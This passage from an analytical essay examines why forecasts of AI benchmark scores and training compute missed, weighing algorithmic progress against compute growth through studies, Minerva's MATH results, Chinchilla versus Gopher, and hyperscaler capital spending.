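Scher measures how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because developers know the capability is possible and can train on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the compute. The forecasts that missed were mostly about the best score anyone would reach by some date. Those forecasts depended little on how much compute others needed to match that score a year later, so Scher's 16 to 60 is the wrong figure for explaining the misses.

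Scher's method also overstates progress when the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first to pass one threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less estimated compute. Methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week. The fitted line implies that efficiency rose about 30,000-fold a year at that threshold and about twofold a year at the next one up. A commenter on the analysis argued that the method is unreliable because its results vary this much, and attributed the high average to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. After Scher removed both models, the median was still 16-fold a year and the average 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

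The small experiments, by contrast, understate algorithmic progress. They leave out reinforcement learning and other post-training, which produced many of the gains since 2024, and they miss methods that help only large models. Patel and Han suggest that recipes mattered less for saving compute than for making huge training runs possible, by keeping them from breaking down. The experiments' result on text may also not carry over to large models, because a small model can learn only some of what is in its training data, while a large one can absorb poorer text.

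Better data may explain why some of the gains look implausibly large. Ho points out that a tenfold efficiency gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have mostly moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily or generate for the purpose. Gains from filtering don't support the compute-neglect explanation, because they don't come from more compute. Generated text is harder to classify, since it often comes from a larger model whose training compute isn't counted.

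Ho's 2024 statistical study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because one tracks the price of using a model and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

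### The faster index since April 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues also checked whether progress had sped up. They fitted a line that could bend once to the scores of the most capable models, and the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Those scores rose 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR's time horizons show a similar change, from doubling every seven months to every four. Epoch AI's data to September 2026 suggest that the faster pace has continued.

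If compute caused this, its growth should have jumped too. In their equation, an extra 0.337 units a year requires 0.337 ÷ 0.168, or about 2.0, extra units of ln F a year, which multiplies compute's yearly growth factor by 7.4. If training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have had to start growing 33-fold a year. With the Llama 2 family's value of k, the figure is 24-fold, and with Llama 3.1's it is 75-fold.

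Public evidence suggests that growth in training compute has slowed. According to Ho's review, capabilities rose over the previous year "without much training compute growth". Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs to keep up the pace of progress. A critic of Alexander's essay pointed out that GPT-5 took at most ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so training compute grew at most 2.6-fold a year between them, which is below the long-run trend.

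A better explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and a co-author estimated that the change was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In the equation above, that is 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, slightly more than a year's worth of the extra growth. But the bend comes several months before the first of these models, so they may not fully explain it.

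If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, it contributed about 0.25 units a year both before and after the bend, while better methods contributed about 0.10 before and 0.44 after. Algorithmic progress would then have risen from about 1.8-fold a year to about 13-fold. This rough calculation relies on one uncertain value of k, but it would reconcile several of the estimates in the table. It also suggests that compute had more to do with misses on forecasts that came due by 2023 than on those that came due in 2025.

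The acceleration may not be as sharp as it looks. The rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling that the researchers had decided in advance to flag. Their test also gave false positives 38% of the time on average when run on artificial data with no acceleration. Developers publish little about the compute they use for reinforcement learning, and that compute may have grown very fast from a small base.

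### How much of the progress came from compute

The best evidence for the compute explanation comes from the same 2024 study that produced the threefold figure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Over the same years, actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Together, the two raised effective compute about 22 billion-fold, and compute accounted for 58% of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

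They also divided up the improvement in models' predictions directly. For this they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that introduces the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share depends on which models one compares:

| From | To | More parameters and text | Better methods |
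|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were a common design for language models before the transformer, which current models use. Compute accounted for most of the progress in the years when language models became famous, and its share grew over time. A 2018 forecast that ignored compute would have been badly wrong about GPT-3.

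The study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. On the newer scale, the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, which leaves a little under half of the rise for compute. Since the estimate for methods runs from 0.1 to 0.5, compute's share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Neither study measures how much compute forecasters already expected.

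### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues' low figures for small models led them to a more serious objection, that an algorithm's compute savings can grow with the size of the run. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

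They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better balance between a model's size and its training text, which also matters more in larger runs, gave a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else together gave 2.6-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the first two make up 88% of the total. On this account, the gains from a few inventions grew as developers used more compute, and analysts who looked only at dates mistook that growth for a steady flow of new ideas.

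If developers keep training one kind of transformer with more and more compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but its advantage over earlier transformers stays at a factor of two.

Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020's methods, so her starting point already included the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Measured against an early transformer, Gundlach and colleagues' figures give a gain of only about 3.7 × 2.6, or just under tenfold, by 2023. Even if all of that gain came after 2020, it is 2.1 times a year rather than three. This estimate leaves out better data and post-training, so it is probably too low, but Cotra's figure of 1.3 for algorithmic progress looks less far off than Alexander suggests.

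The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the researchers extrapolated the curve by about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent inventions still account for most of the gain if the gap between the two curves' slopes changes by 25% either way. But a design that nobody has trained at scale could behave differently at that scale, and few people have worked on making LSTMs scale well.

### Algorithms that depend on experiments

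In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute researchers use for experiments, not on the final training run. Labs have to test ideas on large models to find out which work. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has said that methods that look good at small scale often fail at larger scale.

They combine their equation for algorithmic growth, in which algorithms settle into growing λ/β times as fast as experiment compute, with the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Write g for a yearly growth rate and ε for the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%. Then

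g(time horizon) = ε × [g(training compute) + (λ/β) × g(experiment compute)].

If the two kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Besides treating experiments as the bottleneck, the model assumes that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate and that ε stays the same as models get larger. Whitfill and his colleagues tested the second assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and a single slope fitted both reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They acknowledge that this can't distinguish their model from others with a constant ε. The test therefore gives no evidence on the disputed question of whether experiment compute produces better algorithms. The bend in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the model, because the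 time horizon sped up without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. Total compute for research and experiments may have grown faster, but nobody outside the labs can check.

An appendix adds researchers as a second input, with the weights Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, 0.67 for researchers and 0.33 for experiment compute. Staff numbers grew about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute. If experiment compute grew about as fast as training compute, it therefore still accounts for nearly three fifths of algorithmic progress in this version.

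The model's prediction can be tested within a few years. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. If the model is right, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If methods keep improving at the old rate after compute growth slows, algorithmic progress depends less on compute than the model assumes.

### Error shares when the inputs are tangled

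The first problem for the post-mortems is that the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The table repeats the earlier calculation with different values for the actual rate, changing nothing else.

| Actual algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share of Cotra's error | Compute's share of Davidson's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 58% | 74% |
| 2.1× | 35% | 57% |
| 3× | 24% | 44% |
| 6× | 15% | 30% |
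| 10× | 11% | 25% |

The top two rows come from small experiments that leave out post-training, so they are likely to overstate compute's share. The bottom row includes gains from 2024 and 2025 that should not be projected back to 2020. A value between the second and fourth rows seems reasonable, and in that range compute accounts for less than half of Cotra's error and about half of Davidson's.

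The second problem is that a low forecast of compute may have caused part of the low forecast of algorithmic progress. Suppose Whitfill and his co-authors are right that algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. By Alexander's figures, algorithms grew ln 3.0 ÷ ln 3.6, or 0.86, times as fast as compute. Cotra and Davidson expected compute to grow 2.77-fold a year. If they had known the relationship, they would have forecast algorithmic progress of 2.77^0.86, or 2.4 times a year, which is still below 3 but well above 1.3.

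On that assumption, compute accounts for the gap between 2.4 and 3.0 as well as its own shortfall, and its share of the error rises from 24% to 44%. The same correction to Crox's figures for Davidson raises compute's share from 44% to nearly 80%. With researchers in the model, these two shares fall to about 36% and 64%. They are upper bounds because they depend on the step with the least evidence, but for Davidson they would make compute the main cause.

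Even so, the rest of Cotra's error would not be compute neglect. It comes from not knowing how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute, which she could not have learned from a chart of training runs. Whitfill and his co-authors also assume in one of their checks that training takes about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, so a forecaster watching the largest training runs would have seen only a small part of the compute that was supposedly driving algorithmic progress.

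The link between compute and algorithmic progress can only enlarge an error that a forecaster has already made about compute. The Metaculus crowd forecast slightly too much compute for the largest public training run, so on this theory it should also have been slightly too optimistic about algorithms, and its low benchmark forecasts need another explanation. The theory fits XPT's superforecasters well. Their median forecasts for spending and chip prices imply that compute would grow only about 1.3-fold a year. The same relationship then predicts algorithmic progress of about 1.2-fold a year, and they forecast 1.5-fold. If algorithms do follow compute, their low forecast for algorithms was not a separate mistake, and their compute error explains nearly all of their error about effective compute.

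## Comparisons that hold training compute fixed

Developers sometimes build two models with nearly the same training compute. Any gap between their scores must come from something else, such as the text they trained on, the balance between model size and training, or how they produce answers. One pair covers a single moment and a few benchmarks, so it can't give a yearly rate of progress. But such pairs exist for two well-known misses, the 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU, and in both cases the difference between models with about the same compute covers most of the gap between forecast and result.

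### The MATH contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the 2021 contest in which forecasters badly mispredicted progress on the MATH benchmark. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The best score at the time was 6.9%, slightly above the 5% that Aschenbrenner gives. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, 21% a year later, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, was surprised that they expected such fast progress.

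On 30 June 2022, the day the first question came due, Google reported that its new model, Minerva, had scored 50.3%. That almost matched the forecast for 2025, and the record passed 52% within another year.

The miss depended on a coincidence of timing. No one had published a better score than 6.9% in the meantime, so if Google had published its result a day later, the question would probably have resolved at about half the forecast, and forecasters would have seemed to expect too much. Training compute was growing the whole time, and by that spring Google had already trained PaLM with about eight times the compute of GPT-3. Since a one-day delay would probably have made the forecast too high instead of far too low, the miss is weak evidence that forecasters had misjudged a smooth trend.

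Forecasts for the contest's other benchmarks weren't consistently biased either. They were ten points too low on MMLU, two points too low on a test of recognising actions in videos, and about four points too high on a test of image classifiers under deliberate attack.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. The average payout was only about $20 a question, and the platform limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the best score on MATH in 2026. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50%. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters, as he had himself.

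He then asked why Minerva had done so well. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) lists several changes:

- Google prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought.
- It trained the model further on mathematical text.
- It collected web pages in a way that kept the formulas, which earlier collections had often thrown away.
- It had the model solve each problem many times and submit the most common answer, which Steinhardt credited with almost 17 points.

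His list also includes scale. The largest Minerva model scored 7 points higher than one with about a ninth as many parameters, but he thought further gains from scale alone would be relatively expensive. Most of what the forecasters failed to anticipate was therefore methods rather than scale.

### Separating scale, data and voting

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) report the numbers for a more careful breakdown in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, the Minerva paper. They took the three sizes of Google's PaLM model and trained each further on scientific papers and web pages with formulas. They then gave the models four worked examples followed by the test problems.

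They also tried majority voting, in which a model's answer to a problem is the most common final answer among its solutions. The two smaller models wrote 256 solutions to each problem and the largest wrote 64. Voting works because a problem usually has many wrong answers and only one right one, so correct solutions are more likely to agree than incorrect ones.

The training compute figures below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Extra training is the number of additional tokens (words or pieces of words) as a share of the 780 billion Google had already used to train PaLM.

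| Parameters | PaLM's training compute (FLOP) | Extra training | PaLM on MATH | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 21% | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 14% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

With model size held fixed, training on mathematical text added 13 points to the smallest model's score, 23 to the middle one's and 25 to the largest's. Voting among sampled answers added another 11 to 17 points.

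The gain from scale depended heavily on the methods. Using 68 times as much compute, by going from the smallest model to the largest, added only 7 points to PaLM's score. The same increase added about 20 points with the mathematical text, and 25 with voting as well. Since the gain was more than three times as large with both methods, a defender of the compute explanation can fairly say that the methods needed scale to reach 50%.

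The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, 14.1% to 8.8%, with about 56 times less training compute, including its extra training. It also scored slightly higher on a set of university science problems, 7.7% to 7.1%, a difference of about two problems out of 272. It scored far lower than the largest PaLM on the paper's other two benchmarks, with 16.2% against 56.5% on GSM8k, a set of school word problems, and 35.6% against 58.7% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

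A fairer test is to estimate how far off the forecast would have been if compute had stopped growing. Suppose a forecaster in August 2021 ignored compute growth and assumed that the next record would come from a model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, which was already more than a year old. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle-sized Minerva took about 3.3 × 10²³, including its extra training, and scored 43.4% with voting. The forecast would have been about 31 points too low even if nobody had trained a model much larger than GPT-3.

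| Step | MATH score | Share of the 37.6-point miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contest forecast | 12.7% | |
| GPT-3's compute, PaLM's recipe and mathematical text | 27.6% | 40% |
| Voting | 43.4% | 42% |
| About eight times more compute | 50.3% | 18% |

Compute would get less credit if it were added before the other changes, because PaLM gained only 4.4 points between its middle and largest sizes. Neither of those two models would have beaten the forecast on its own.

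Compute's 18% share of the miss may still be a little low. The largest Minerva model was trained on less than one pass through the mathematical text, while the smaller models had several, and Steinhardt guessed that more training might have added about 5 points. Attributing all 5 points to compute would raise its share to 28%.

GPT-3 had not beaten GPT-2 on MATH, so a forecaster who checked the larger model would have found little reason to expect higher scores. This weakens another objection, that forecasters started from the 6.9% record set by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Extrapolating from that record alone would be a real form of compute neglect, because developers were already using far more compute.

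If the mathematical text had contained the test problems, memorisation could explain some of the improvement. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the web pages in the training data for 100 problems that the middle-sized model had answered correctly and with high confidence, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. The samples are small, but the results make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation.

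A better reason for caution is that MATH may have been unusually easy to improve on. Its problems use a special notation for formulas that ordinary web text mostly lacks. Training the smallest PaLM model on MATH's practice problems raised its score from 1.5% to 5.6%, but the same training did not improve the score of Minerva, which had already been trained on plenty of mathematics.

On GSM8k, whose problems are in plain English, training on mathematical text raised the largest model's score by only about 2 points. Most of the improvement came from scale, which took PaLM from 4.1% to 56.5%. If Steinhardt had included GSM8k in his contest, the forecasters might have lost more accuracy by neglecting compute.

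### Chinchilla, Gopher and the MMLU miss

DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 325 billion tokens, and later trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.34 trillion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* puts the compute at 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

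Chinchilla's score resolved the contest's MMLU question in June 2022, when the forecast was 57.1%. The forecast missed by 10.4 points, and 7.5 of those points are the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which used practically the same training compute. Without Chinchilla, a larger model might still have passed Gopher's record of 60%. But the forecast would have been nearly right for a model with Gopher's compute and the older balance between model size and amount of training text.

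Gopher used only 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored 16 points higher on MMLU when both models were given a few examples. Steinhardt tentatively lists better training, more compute and perhaps better data as possible reasons for the gains on this benchmark.

GPT-3 and the middle size of PaLM are another near match, with GPT-3 taking 8% more compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, on which PaLM did much better than guessing while GPT-3 did not. Neither did Google's older LaMDA, despite having nearly twice PaLM's compute. The list includes only tasks where PaLM came out ahead, so it can't be used to estimate how large the average advantage was. Still, someone who knew the compute of all three models could have ranked them in the wrong order on these tasks.

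### Compute-equivalent gain

A point on MATH and a point on MMLU are not worth the same, which makes methods hard to compare. Researchers including Tom Davidson addressed this by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

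1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance p* after adding the new method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a plain model needs five times the training compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. Often nobody has trained a plain model that is exactly as good, so the researchers use the largest plain model that the improved one beats, which gives a lower bound. Their table lists a gain of more than 67 on mathematics for Minerva's training on mathematical text, because the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH and 67 is the ratio between the largest and smallest PaLM models.

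On this benchmark, voting raised scores about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute. The middle-sized Minerva scored 43.4% with voting, while the largest Minerva, which had about eight times the training compute, scored 33.6% with a single answer. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva with voting scored just below a model with about seven times its training compute.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than twentyfold. Adapting the model usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Their largest figures should be treated with caution. They estimate that training on mathematical text and voting among answers were together worth more than a 2,000-fold increase in training compute on mathematics, but the PaLM family covers only a 68-fold range of compute, so no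 direct comparison within it could produce that number.

The researchers ran no experiments of their own, and the tests in the papers they drew on were probably chosen to suit the methods being introduced. Gains can also be very narrow. Training a model on human examples and ratings improved its ability to follow instructions more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would, but didn't help on many other language benchmarks. Extra training compute tends to help more broadly.

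This narrowness matters a lot for forecasting when AI will transform the economy, but much less for forecasting a benchmark score. MATH consists of competition problems, so a method that helps only with competition mathematics can still make a MATH forecast badly wrong.

### A smaller GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. But GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The publication Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the hundredfold increases between earlier generations.

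The explanation is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, and extra post-training became worthwhile.

Epoch AI illustrates the resulting tenfold saving in pretraining with rough costs for a model like GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the new techniques would produce an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, for about a ninth of the total cost.

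OpenAI could have applied the post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and probably got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and compute, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

Extra compute was still improving models about as much as it always had, but better methods were improving them more for the same money. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024 that differed mainly in size, and tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used them to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should gain from having ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the estimate. But an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's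 smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

The compute record fits poorly with the neglect explanation for forecasts that came due in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but those models were often not the best ones. A forecaster who assumed no growth in compute would have underestimated the compute used for most of the best models by less than a factor of three, while one who extended the fivefold trend would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 18 by the end of the period.

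DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to a base model it had already trained. The two models share a pretraining run, so R1's gains over the base model came from post-training and from thinking longer before answering. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. After adjusting for differences in design, it puts GPT-4.5's compute advantage at 70 to 140 times.

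### When a method uses compute

Voting and long reasoning both use inference compute, and reinforcement learning now takes a large share of training budgets. Some of the gains credited to methods may therefore come from compute.

If the 15.8 points that voting added to the middle-sized Minerva count as a gain from compute, compute's share of the MATH miss rises from 18% to 60%. Compute would then be the main cause, and no reasonable adjustment to the other figures would change that.

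Majority voting on MATH took very little compute compared with pretraining. MATH has 5,000 test problems, and the largest Minerva model generated 64 solutions to each, with a limit of 512 tokens per solution. That is at most 164 million tokens, or about 0.02% of the number used to pretrain PaLM, and less than 0.1% with the prompts included. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have used majority voting in 2020.

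More votes would not have helped much either, because 64 already gave 97% of the accuracy that the team reached with many more. Forecasters did not know that a model would often produce the right answer if it could try repeatedly. In 256 attempts per problem, the middle-sized Minerva found a properly reasoned solution to at least 68% of the problems, but its single best guess was right only 27.6% of the time. Even an accurate chart of training compute would not have shown this.

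The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, because it uses much more compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, so the first reasoning models gained a lot from a small increase in compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pretraining compute after four months and be ten times as large after eight. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that the growth could not last much more than another year.

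Growth in reinforcement learning can count as a change in method or as an increase in compute, depending on the period. Much of the early gain came from discovering that this kind of training worked. Later gains depend increasingly on how much of it a developer can pay for, so leaving it out of the compute total is a form of compute neglect.

Synthetic data further complicates these comparisons. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the large one. If it should, some small models that look extremely efficient owe that apparent efficiency to a much larger training run. This problem doesn't arise for Minerva, whose extra text came from papers and web pages.

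The broadest definition counts all the compute a developer uses for research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to training runs or serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship model that year, GPT-5, took less compute. By this measure, OpenAI mostly shifted compute to other uses when it built GPT-5, rather than saving it.

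A 1.8-fold increase in spending is still well below the four- to fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for frontier training runs. Even if each dollar bought 40% more computing, research compute would have grown only about 2.5-fold. Under the broad definition, compute may help explain progress in 2025, but it didn't grow fast enough to count as a surge that forecasters overlooked.

The two definitions of compute also suggest different remedies. If only the final training run counts, growth in compute explains about a fifth of the MATH miss in 2022 and very little of any miss in 2025. If voting, reasoning, reinforcement learning and experiments also count, it explains well over half of the MATH miss and a larger but uncertain part of the recent misses. But people who recommend watching compute usually mean the size of training runs and the money behind them. In 2021 that advice would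 have led a forecaster to PaLM, which scored 8.8% on MATH.

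## The order of results and spending

Tracking spending helps a forecaster only if spending changes before results do. In the data-centre boom, the results seem to have come first. The cost of training runs fits that order much less well, because it had been rising for years before ChatGPT. Several analysts who knew about the rise expected it to stop.

### What happened when

| Date | Results and money | Forecasts |
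|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | |
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | Cotra's model follows later in the year |
| April 2021 | | Metaculus closes its question on the largest training run of early 2023 |
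| August 2021 | | Hypermind forecasters predict MATH and MMLU scores |
| June 2022 | Minerva scores 50.3% on MATH | The first Hypermind questions come due; XPT opens |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 but does not announce it | |
| October 2022 | | XPT closes |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | |
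| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |

Microsoft invested in OpenAI five months after GPT-2 and again less than two months after ChatGPT, which fits the idea that results attract investment. But two deals are weak evidence, and newspapers were reporting talks about the second one in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

GPT-4 is harder to fit into this account. OpenAI finished training it three months before ChatGPT's release, on a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 chips that would have cost about $800 million to buy. Epoch AI estimates that purchases of up to $1 billion take about half a year to arrive, so whoever committed the money probably did so around the end of 2021, after seeing GPT-3 but before seeing the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

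The best-known misses also came before the boom. Forecasters were far too low on MATH and MMLU in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so foreseeing what companies would spend after it would not have helped them. XPT differs because most of its AI questions depended on models that developers built with the money that came later. Its participants finished a month before ChatGPT and two months after OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in private.

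### What the big companies spent

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings, servers and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend the most on data centres. Some counts of their capex cover only purchases, while others also include finance leases, which are long leases that work much like purchases.

| Year | Narrower counts | Counts with finance leases |
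|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $70 billion | |
| 2020 | $94 billion | |
| 2021 | about $125 billion | |
| 2022 | about $150 billion | |
| 2023 | about $145 billion | |
| 2024 | $224 billion | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $359 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |

The figures for 2019 and for 2021 to 2023 are rough totals from the companies' annual reports. The 2020 figure and the narrower 2024 figure come from a chart on the data site Voronoi. The narrower 2025 figure is from Bloomberg, as quoted in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The wider counts are from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so any yearly total is somewhat imprecise.

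Spending grew almost 30% a year from 2019 to 2022. Amazon accounted for most of the growth up to 2021, when it was building warehouses for pandemic shoppers. The total fell slightly in 2023. Faster growth began roughly a year after ChatGPT's release, with spending rising by about half in 2024 and by two thirds in 2025. The companies' latest guidance implies a rise of about three quarters in 2026.

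Other evidence points to the same order. In CIO Dive, John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research, dates the rapid growth in both capital spending and data-centre capacity to ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than during a surge in 2023. Companies seem to have bought chips first and built more data centres afterwards, as we would expect if ChatGPT set off the boom. But a single boom can't settle the question, and some of the rise in 2024 was probably a recovery from the previous year's cutbacks.

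Once the boom was under way, people could forecast spending quite well by extending the trend. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capex at the four companies plus Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023. That trend implied $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the companies spent $156.1 billion.

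At the start of 2026, analysts and the companies themselves expected slower growth than the trend implied, and their forecasts were less accurate than the trend even though they had more information. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the four companies' combined guidance rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Their spending in the third quarter alone was more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' finance departments guessed low even though they can hardly have overlooked their own budgets.

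These sums are a poor guide to the cost of training any particular model. The companies also use their data centres for search, video and cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of frontier models. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, roughly a thousandth of the four companies' 2025 capex. A forecaster could therefore have failed to predict the entire data-centre boom and still been about right on training runs.

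### What a single training run cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses while the run uses it, plus electricity. The estimate starts with the price of the chips, servers and networking, and assumes that hardware is worth 72% of its purchase price after a year because better chips appear. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out.

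Training costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, but were about twice as high. The cost of any single model depends heavily on how cost is defined. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million by the first method, a twentieth of the price of its hardware. Neither figure includes staff, who made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the four models the researchers studied in full.

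By this measure, the growth started long before ChatGPT. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in mid-2020 at rental prices, or about half that for a developer with its own chips. If that cost rose 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $25–50 million by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and $120–240 million by the end of 2024. GPT-4's $40 million is inside the first range, and the $178 million at which Metaculus resolved its later question is inside the second. XPT's superforecasters predicted $35 million for the end of 2024, well below the second range. They would have done better just by assuming that costs would keep rising as before.

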